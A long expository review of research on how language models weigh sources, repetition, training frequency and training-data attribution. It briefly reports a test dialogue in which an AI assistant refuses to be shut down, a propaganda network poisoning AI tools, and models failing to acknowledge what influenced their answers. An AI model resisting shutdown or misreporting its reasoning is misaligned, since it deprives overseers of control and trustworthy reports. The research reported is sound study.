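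The theory concerns what observers find convincing, but similar reasoning explains when a cue is valid. Suppose 80 per cent of reliable pages and 20 per cent of unreliable ones have a list of references. Finding such a list multiplies the odds that a page is reliable by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. If references become so easy to add that 80 per cent of unreliable pages have them too, the factor falls to 1 and the cue no longer helps to identify reliable pages. If unreliable publishers add references more often than reliable ones do, finding them lowers the odds that a page is reliable.

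A reference is a partial warrant, so it deters dishonest writers only if readers check it. Most of the historians who praised the College's references did not check them, and most people in Ding and colleagues' experiment did not check references either. Language models can now write a plausible list of sources in seconds. Many people reward a text simply for having references, and training a model to do the same would give publishers a reason to invent them.

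A sentence that repeats the user's question and a famous name in the body of a page are both weak credibility cues, because the page's author can easily add them. The web address that a search tool reports is harder to fake because the page's author doesn't write it, although a swindler can still register a similar-looking address. A long record of accuracy is even harder to fake, because the only honest way to get one is to be accurate.

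### How to combine reports that disagree

Bayes' rule shows how much a source's reliability and independence should matter. Suppose that either A or B is true and that both are equally likely before anyone reports. A source that is right with probability $r$ will say A with probability $r$ if A is true and $1-r$ if B is true. Its saying A therefore multiplies the odds of A by $r/(1-r)$, and its saying B divides them by the same amount. If the sources make their errors independently, the factors multiply:

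$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{reports})}{P(B \mid \text{reports})} = \prod_{i \text{ says } A} \frac{r_i}{1-r_i} \;\prod_{j \text{ says } B} \frac{1-r_j}{r_j}.$$

Consider a case in which one source, right 90 per cent of the time, says A, and several others, each right 60 per cent of the time, say B. The first contributes a factor of $0.9/0.1 = 9$ in favour of A, and each of the others contributes a factor of $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ in favour of B.

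| Sources that say B | Odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | $9/1.5^3 \approx 2.67$ | 73% |
| Six independent sources | $9/1.5^6 \approx 0.79$ | 44% |
| Six copies of one report | $9/1.5 = 6$ | 86% |

So six mediocre sources can outweigh one good one, but only if they didn't get their information from each other. Misjudging a source's reliability matters just as much. If the better source is actually right only 75 per cent of the time, its factor is 3, and the probability of A against three independent sources falls from 73 to 47 per cent. A source that is right half the time has a factor of 1, so it should not change the probability.

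Real reports are often only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact weights for three agreeing reports with a common origin, each right 65 per cent of the time. If the correlation between the reports' correctness is 0.3, the three are worth about 1.7 independent reports, and if it is 0.6, they are worth about 1.3.

A reader can't tell from two reports alone whether the second is independent or copied from the first. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule that uses only what the reports say can be right in both cases, because the reports look the same in each. The reader needs to know where each report came from. Even pages by separate authors may not be independent if language models wrote them, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes,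 especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

The rule also needs a good estimate of each source's reliability. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a program that used Bayesian updating to decide which facts an AI agent should remember. When the program treated all sources as equally reliable, it scored 67.1, worse than keeping the latest report (73.5). When it was given the sources' true reliabilities, it scored 100, compared with 74.3 for keeping the latest report.

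Appearance and fame are not in the formula, but either can help a reader estimate $r$. Reputation is often the best estimate available, because few readers have a source's full record. A model does not need reputation to judge a claim it can check directly, such as a sum, but if it ignored reputation for other claims, it would treat a registry office and a stranger alike.

### Objections to deference, and some replies

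Institutions can go wrong in ways their general reputation hides. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists can capture institutions and that institutions tend to reproduce social inequalities, such as those of race and gender. On such matters, a marginalised person may be more credible than the institution that drowns them out.

One reply is that the Bayesian rule weighs a source by its record of accuracy, not its rank, and that record can differ by subject. Models can make such distinctions. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), five of six models extended a source's record from one natural cause to another, but not to spiritual causes. The rule also gives weight to people without standing, since six independent witnesses who are each right 60 per cent of the time outweigh an institution that is right 90 per cent of the time.

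This reply doesn't help a lone dissenter who happens to be right, because the rule favours the institution until more evidence arrives, and a captured institution may control much of that evidence. But the reply does give the model a reason to mention the dissent. If 73 per cent for A leaves 27 per cent for B, presenting A as settled would mislead the user.

Another objection is that people disagree about credibility, so there is no single human judgement to copy. Pennycook and Rand's results only partly support this. Rand told MIT News that Democrats and Republicans disagree about mainstream outlets, but that "basically everybody" distrusts the fake and hyperpartisan sites. A developer could therefore use lay opinion to exclude the worst sources without deciding which newspaper is best. But both experiments were American, and Rand warned that the results might not apply elsewhere.

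Wan and colleagues also suggest that users may not want a model to choose sources for them. The model could instead summarise both sides or ask the user what they meant. That seems right for some disputes, but a model that summarises still has to choose which pages to include and how much space to give each. Treating a large study and an invented one as two equal sides would also mislead people.

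Users seem to want models to weigh the reliability of sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, and most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Most also said they would trust and use a model less if it didn't. Respondents were endorsing a general principle, though, and they might still object when a model discounts their favourite newspaper.

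Developers could instead show users how reliable each source is and leave the decision to them. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested this by adding credibility labels to people's social feeds and search results. After three weeks, the labels had not changed, on average, how much news people read from low-quality sources, or noticeably reduced belief in popular misinformation. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports better results from a simulated social network. People may pay more attention to labels in such an experiment than in weeks of ordinary browsing.

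### Whether models follow the rule

In tests, older models only partly followed Bayes' rule. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were. Correct evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence on science questions from 85 to 94 per cent and its accuracy from 67 to 84 per cent. Evidence taken from an unrelated question lowered confidence to 71 per cent, though it should have changed nothing. On mathematics problems, false evidence raised confidence from 74 to 93 per cent while accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent.

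A more exact test is to tell a model how reliable a source is and measure how far the source's hint moves the model's answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) did this with four-option questions. If a source is right with probability $r$ and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by $3r/(1-r)$. A source that is right 25 per cent of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. Yet a Qwen and a Gemma model moved towards the answers of such sources, and even of sources declared to be worse than chance.

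Models also give too little weight to what they believed before. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, estimated the weight a model gives its initial preference when a tool or user suggests another answer. Under Bayes' rule this weight is 1, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models they measured. At a weight of 0.4, a model that initially thought its own answer nine times as likely as the alternative would treat it as only 2.4 times as likely ($9^{0.4}$), before counting the new evidence.

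Kawada and Kellis's results also count against simply trusting models to check claims for themselves, because a model can reject a wrong claim when checking it without this affecting its later answer. On some logic problems, models that had rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when asked to answer the question.

Models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable sources when the sources were real news sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues attributed numerical claims to 132 sites at random, so a site's reliability was unrelated to the claim's accuracy. The correlation between a site's reliability and how far models moved their answers towards its figure was only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for popularity. In matched pairs of claims, models moved further towards the more reliable site's figure only 51 or 52 per cent of the time. Newer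 and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but not at favouring reliable sites.

GPT-6 Sol did much better in Zhang and colleagues' invented scenarios, where it always chose the answer from the source with the better record. The rule requires this when two sources disagree and nothing else favours either answer.

The most recent models can also do the full calculation when they have all the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four models puzzles with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each made three reports. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right, and the prompt included enough information to calculate the exact probability. The researchers then added an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source, a common remedy for double counting.

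When the reports were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly in all 744 puzzles, and their answers got worse. The average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, very close to the increase the instruction would cause for a reader who had previously made no errors. Both models had evidently been applying Bayes' rule nearly perfectly without the instruction. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 puzzles, but its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

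## Whether repetition outweighs the source

A copy of a report adds no evidence, so under Bayes' rule six copies count as one. People still tend to find a statement truer after seeing it twice. Language models also respond to repetition, which can occur in the input, when several documents make the same claim, or in pretraining, when the claim appears many times in the training text. Experimenters can control the input exactly. Repetition in pretraining is harder to study because the corpora are huge, many companies don't disclose them, and few researchers can afford to train a large model twice to see what difference a claim made.

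### Two names or two copies

By 2024, teams led by Jian Xie and Zhuoran Jin had found that models tend to side with the majority when documents disagree. But the majority side usually has both more text and more sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert separated these two effects, using the same invented records as in their work on source rankings. They paired a table from a government agency, the type of source their models trusted most, with a conflicting table from a social media user, which ranked near the bottom. They strengthened the user's side in three ways and measured how much the models' preference for the agency changed.

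| What the model saw on the social media side | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table headed with both users' names | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

The 13 models responded much more to a repeated table than to an additional source. On these averages, a second copy of the table shifted them by about 28 to 30 points, and a second name by only 4 to 6. Every model favored the social media side when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from one person, but the models still favored the agency when two names appeared above a single table. A model that counted sources would instead shift about equally whenever two users agreed, and not at all when one user's table appeared twice.

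If the models overlooked the second name in a crowded heading, that could explain the small shift for a single table with two names, but not the 30-point shift when there was no second name.

Staying with the agency may also have been correct. If the agency is right 90 per cent of the time and each user 60 per cent, two independent users who agree multiply the odds of their answer by $1.5^2 = 2.25$, while the agency multiplies the odds of its answer by 9. Switching to a user's answer because that user's table appears twice is clearly a mistake.

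Whether repetition outweighs a source depends on how strongly the model favours that source. Gemma-3-4B only slightly favoured the agency over a social media user, so almost any shift would have reversed its choice. It favoured the agency over an unsourced table by much more, nearly 30 points, but Schuster and colleagues found that repeating the unsourced table shifted its preference by 45.9 points. Most of the models likewise preferred an unsourced table shown twice to a sourced table shown once. Repetition had its largest effect when neither table had a source, so the source names still had some effect.

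The experiment used exact copies of whole tables, whereas copied claims on the web are often reworded. It also tested open models that are now well behind the best. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires in Shao and colleagues' puzzles, so they might not be misled by a duplicated table, at least when the prompt makes clear where each report came from.

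The weakness matters because a propagandist can publish the same story on a hundred sites more easily than acquire the reputation of a statistics office. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 NewsGuard report that found a Moscow-based network of supposed news sites had got Russian propaganda into Western AI tools.

### How far this resembles the illusory truth effect

Schuster and colleagues call the result a correlate of the illusory truth effect. In both cases, a single repetition has an effect even though it adds no evidence, and it can override the reader's judgment of the source. But Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's students encountered a statement again after two weeks, and the usual explanation is that they mistook the ease of reading it for truth. A model has both copies in front of it at once and needn't remember anything, and nobody measured anything like ease. The models also chose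 between two answers, whereas the students rated how true each statement was.

The effect of distrust is also hard to compare between people and models. People who learned at the outset that a source was unreliable later rated its repeated statements as less true than new ones. The social media username did not protect the models from repetition in this way, but it is a much weaker warning than being told that a speaker lies. A fairer comparison would be to tell the model that this user is usually wrong and then repeat the table.

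A closer parallel would be a model judging, with no documents in its context, a false claim that appeared many times in its pretraining data. *CogBias* (2026) makes this comparison, citing evidence that models can be highly confident about incorrect information they have seen often.

### Instructions and retraining

Schuster and colleagues first tried to correct the repetition bias by telling the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility. They added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction moved preferences back toward the agency, and it worked better against a table repeated under one name than against two tables under different names, as it should. But only the largest Llama model returned to the ranking it had shown without repetition. A shorter instruction that mentioned credibility but not repetition worked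 slightly less well.

They then retrained Gemma-3-4B by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Here both were the same model. The teacher stayed frozen, while the student received a small set of extra adjustable parameters. Each training example consisted of an input $C'_U$ with two conflicting tables and an input $C'_R$ that was identical except that one table appeared twice. If $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give the two answers, the training loss is

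$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_R)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary inputs so it doesn't lose its source preferences. The second term penalises the student if its answer to the input with a repeated table differs from the teacher's answer to the input without one. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which gives the second term four times the weight of the first.

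Suppose the teacher gives the agency's answer a probability of 60 per cent without repetition, and the student gives it 30 per cent after seeing the rival table twice. The divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.7) \approx 0.19$. Training brings the student back to 60 per cent, which reduces the divergence to zero. The student therefore learns to ignore the extra copy, regardless of how much weight it initially gave each source.

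The training set had 1,500 examples built from 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used 361 other entities, with sources that were absent from the student's training: government agencies and social media users. The results are for the retraining combined with the credibility instruction, averaged over seven training runs.

| Conflict | Shift caused by repetition (points) | Preference for the agency without repetition (points) |
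|---|---|---|
| Agency against no source | 45.9 before, 9.55 after | 29.6 before, 21.5 after |
| Agency against social media user | 33.2 before, 7.2 after | 3.4 before, 9.1 after |

In the conflict with an unsourced table, the bias fell by 79.2 per cent and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the agency. In the conflict with a social media user, the bias fell by 78.3 per cent and the model's preference for the agency grew.

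This is a good result for so little training, but it comes from one small model on one kind of table. The training examples also repeated a table only under the same name, where the correct response was always to ignore the copy, so the student had no practice with an independent second source, which ought to count. Developers could remove exact duplicates before the model reads anything, and Schuster and colleagues accept that this would solve the problem in their set-up. On real pages, detecting every rewording would be difficult, and a filter that ignored the sources could remove agreement between independent sources along with the copies.

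### How often a fact appears in training

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on repetition in pretraining. The researchers counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with about 10,000.

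To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people had done. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, although they had the background text in front of them. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions. These documents made up about 30 per cent of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

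Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents counted as relevant and found that only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27 per cent contained some useful information. Documents are also counted regardless of who wrote them or whether they are right. A page that places Dante's birth in Florence and a page that denies it both count, because both mention Dante and Florence.

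Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that models may choose a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer. Their project page gives the hypothetical example of a model naming Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" occurs with "Toronto" more often than with "Ottawa". Fine-tuning on a less biased selection of facts helped models memorise the rare facts in that selection, but not recall other rare facts. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, give a similar explanation of why models learn new facts poorly when fine-tuned on a few texts. The models tend to learn which words go together rather than the fact that connects them.

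Newer work confirms that frequency matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model through training and found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model could recall it, in every language tested. The link appeared early and grew stronger. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that a model recognises a fact more easily when the statement puts a common name before a rare one than when a logically equivalent statement puts the rare name first.

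But the number of documents that mention both names leaves much of what a model learns unexplained. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents about a fact generally helped a model learn it and removing them generally hindered it, but neither effect was consistent. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers further trained an English model on Persian text that contained no sentence naming both the subject and the object of certain facts. The model still got 30.1 per cent of one group of these facts right in Persian. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered this to 24.4 per cent, about the same as the original English model's score. Removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference.

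*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller effect. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia, then trained another after deleting every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact the first model had learned. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on facts with adequate support in the corpus fell by 3.2 percentage points from 20.5 per cent. The net drop was small because the second model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts the first had learned but got right others that the first had missed. Deleting most mentions of Warsaw, for instance, could make a model less likely to choose it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

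A model can also get a fact right without having read it, by inferring it from related information. If it has learned that people with a certain kind of surname usually come from Poland, it will often guess the birthplace of someone with such a surname correctly, even if every sentence about that person has been deleted from its training data.

### When the more frequent claim is false

A model that only followed frequency would still be right fairly often, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) quantifies this for a case where half the documents give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among $N$ wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer $0.5/N$. With ten wrong answers, the correct one is ten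 times as probable as any one of them, even though the model has no information about which documents are reliable.

The same work also tested whether models prefer the truth when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Each problem appeared exactly twice in training, once with the correct answer and once with a random error. A model of 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59.0 per cent of the time, while models of 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. A possible reason is that correct answers to related problems follow a common rule, which is easier to learn than a list of unconnected mistakes. That advantage might disappear if the mistakes were consistent with one another. A coordinated falsehood would then be especially dangerous, because the people behind it repeat one version and make their other claims consistent with it.

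Real disputes often involve two respectable accounts, one much more widely reported than the other. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested whether models recall both. When the number of documents supporting the dominant account was one standard deviation higher, models gave incomplete answers 14.2 percentage points more often. When the number supporting the less common account was one standard deviation higher, models gave both accounts 15.1 points more often. These are correlations, and the researchers estimated the counts from their own web corpus because developers seldom disclose their training data. Still, the results suggest that a minority view needs some repetition before a model will mention it at all, however good its sources are.

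Frequency and reputation are also partly linked in training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* notes that developers often repeat curated, high-quality text more than its share of the web would warrant. A developer who trusts an encyclopedia more than a gossip site might include the encyclopedia three times and the gossip site once, so the encyclopedia's reputation affects how often its text appears in training.

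### Tracing an answer to training documents

Document counts can show that frequency matters in general, but not which documents influenced a particular answer. Researchers try to estimate this with training-data attribution. The ideal test would be to remove one document, retrain the model from scratch, and see how the answer changes. Repeating this for millions of documents is infeasible, so researchers approximate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

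The approximation starts from a small change to the training problem. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and let $L(z_i, \theta)$ be the loss on training document $z_i$. Give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters are then

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

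If $f$ is the log-probability of the answer under study, the influence of $z$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ increases from zero:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find $\nabla f$, the direction in which changing the parameters would make the answer more probable.
2. Find $\nabla L$ for a training document. Training on the document pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
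3. Correct for curvature with $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss bends in each direction. Where it bends sharply, the other documents resist any change.
4. Multiply and add up. A positive score means that more weight on this document would make the answer more probable.

In a toy model with two parameters, let $\nabla f = (2, 1)$. One document has the loss gradient $(-2, -1)$ and another has $(-4, 3)$. Both score 5 without the curvature correction. If the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so that $H$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the scores become 2 and −1. The negative score means that the second document makes the answer slightly less likely.

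For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore treated the layers as independent and replaced each layer's part of the matrix with a product of much smaller matrices. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compressed each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but their index of 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

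Grosse and colleagues found that many training documents influenced a model's answers, rather than a few that it had memorised. In larger models, the most influential texts were related to the answer in more abstract ways. One test used a fixed dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene about leaving a lonely computer behind.

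Word order mattered more than expected. A passage had significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. A sentence that mentions Florence before Dante might therefore do little to help a model say where Dante was born, however reliable its author.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

The documents that most influence a language model's answer to a factual question only sometimes state the fact, according to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, then searched the top 500 for the answer. They found it for 55 per cent of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30 per cent of those put to the larger one, whose questions were more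 obscure, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents almost never contained the answer, but they did include worked examples of the same method.

The 5 million documents were a sample of the corpus, so some documents that stated the answer may have been left out of the sample. Chang and colleagues removed this doubt by searching the entire corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model for 5,415 facts. They compared their attribution method, TrackStar, with two ordinary search methods that don't use the model: BM25, which matches keywords, and Gecko, which compares embeddings. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

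| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the answer. In a separate test with Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90 points.

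Many of the influential passages only made the answer a better guess. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which at least supports the inference. Some top passages were noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games, which ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

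The extra training step measures how a passage would change the finished model, not how it changed the model during training. If a model learned early on that Munich is in Germany, another passage saying so will change it little and score low, even if the model learned the fact from similar passages. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why passages stating very common facts rank lower than expected. The test also favors TrackStar, which selects passages by their estimated effect on the same finished model. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the model is real, but the figures probably exaggerate how little the plain statements contributed during training. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer.

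Later studies disagree about how well attribution works. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions, one attribution method, performed poorly in most tests. Li, Zhao and colleagues blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) is more favourable. It tested attribution methods on training data whose answers had been consistently altered, so that keyword search no longer led to the right documents. Attribution methods then beat keyword search, and removing the documents they identified changed the models' answers the most.

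Sindlinger and colleagues provide perhaps the most direct check. They knew from retraining which facts their model had learned from the deleted sentences, and they tested whether influence functions would pick out those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the top ten results were of the right kind, but for facts the best method's figure was 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. Of the ten most influential sentences for a Wikipedia fact, an average of 66 per cent mentioned only one of its two names and 19 per cent mentioned both. Their models were small, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones may rely more on plain statements.

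For checking an answer, a document that states the fact is usually more useful than one that changed how likely the model was to give that answer. *DataDignity* (2026) treats finding a document that states the fact as a separate task. Its test collection includes decoys that cover the topic but omit the fact needed for the answer, so a method can't succeed by matching the topic alone.

### What attribution can show about trust

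An influence score can help explain a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues looked at 1,592 questions that their model got wrong and found a passage supporting the wrong answer in 28.5 per cent of cases. Many of these answers were also correct, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. In most of the other cases, the influential passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. A developer could remove a false document, but that wouldn't stop a model from guessing.

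Scores of this kind can't show that a model trusted a document. Ruis and colleagues found that Wikipedia was among the most influential sources for factual questions. The model may have learned to rely on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia also states facts plainly, tends to name the subject first, and may have appeared more than once in the training data. Any of these could raise its scores, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A low score doesn't show distrust either, since the model may already have learned everything in the document.

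A model is also unlikely to learn a source's reputation from any one document. If it favours a statistics office over an anonymous account, it probably learned this from thousands of passages in which people cited one and doubted the other. Each passage's influence could be too small to detect. Most of these studies also trace influence only through pretraining. Ruis and colleagues took their answers from fine-tuned models but left the fine-tuning data out of the calculation, so they would have missed any deference to sources that the models learned from it.

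Asking a model what persuaded it is not a reliable way to find out, even when the influence is in the input and easy to verify. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) took cases where a suggestion in the prompt had demonstrably affected a model's answer and asked the model whether it had used the suggestion. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged the influence in 10 per cent of these cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 55 per cent. However, GPT-5.5 also credited the suggestion in 23 per cent of cases where it had made no difference.

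*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively useful for explaining why some examples mattered. But a ranking of documents can't explain why a model trusts some claims more than others. Researchers would have to train a model on equally frequent, similarly worded claims that differ only in the named source, then test which ones it treats as true.

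## Whether training teaches a model which sources are reliable

If a source is repeatedly right during training, a model could start to absorb that source's new claims more readily. Researchers can test this with invented sources, which the model won't have encountered in pretraining. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) used random six-character strings as sources.

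### Two random tags

The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. The researchers had six questions about each person, such as what the person did and what region they lived in. They replaced every name with a random alias, so the model might read that "xyz" was a queen without reading who xyz was. Separate documents, called definitions, supplied the name. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

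The procedure had two stages of training and a test:

1. The model trained on definitions and on questions with their answers. Under one tag, every definition was right, so the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Under the other tag, every definition was wrong. One might identify abc as Socrates, for example, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases for new people, with no questions or answers. Some of these definitions had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one.
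3. The researchers asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions more accurately about aliases that had appeared under the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for distinguishing the tags, and it learned to predict the definitions equally well under both. But it used those under the unreliable tag less when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produced it.

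This happened only when the tags helped predict whether a definition was true. When half the definitions under each tag were true, the model treated the two tags alike, and the gap between them grew as the tags became more informative. When 95 per cent of the definitions under the good tag were true and 95 per cent of those under the bad tag were false, the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence about a particular alias. It absorbed false definitions under the good tag more than true ones under the bad tag, although it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false ones. This is much like a reader believing a trusted newspaper's rare mistake over a tabloid's rare scoop.

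One result remains unexplained. Some definitions in the second stage carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on aliases with the reliable tag. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, much as Hovland and Weiss suspected that *Pravda*'s name did more harm than Oppenheimer's did good. That would explain why the reliable tag had no advantage over a new one, but not why the model did worse with it.

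### How a tag can change what a model learns

Suppose the model takes a training step of size $\eta$ on a definition $d$. The step changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(d)$, so the loss on a question $q$ about the same alias changes by roughly

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(d).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also makes the right answer more probable, but if they are perpendicular, the model can learn the definition without getting better at answering the question. The dot product of the two gradients is the influence score used in training-data attribution, without the correction for curvature.

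Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared these gradients for the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients were more closely aligned under the reliable tag. The first stage had therefore already made the model's answers more sensitive to new definitions from the reliable source. The researchers don't know exactly what produces the alignment. One theory predicts that it will weaken if each training step averages over more documents. The effect did weaken, but the model also got worse on all the tests, so this result is hard to interpret.

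The model may instead store which tag introduced an alias and discount the definition when it answers. To check, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity as it processed a question. The classifiers failed when the definitions were in the usual order, so the model probably discounts definitions while learning, not while answering. People in Begg, Anas and Farinacci's experiment had to remember that a liar had made a statement in order to discount it later, but the model apparently didn't need to store the source.

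When the tag came at the end of the definition, it had no effect on questions about the name and a weaker effect on other questions. A language model processes text from left to right, so a source that appears after a claim can't affect how the model processes the claim.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones, partly because the task requires background knowledge, such as knowing that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. In a version with numbers instead of people, a much smaller model trained from scratch also showed a weak effect.

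### Invented news sources that contradict each other

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots from two fictional news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description with no source that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

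| How often the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

A model that must give a single answer does best if it always follows the better source. Following TechNews 92 per cent of the time, when it is right only 75 per cent of the time, therefore does not show that the model trusts it too much. The researchers did not measure how confident the model was in each answer, which they would have needed to do to test for calibrated trust. They tested whether the model could recall the better outlet's description, but early tests of whether it would act on that description were inconclusive.

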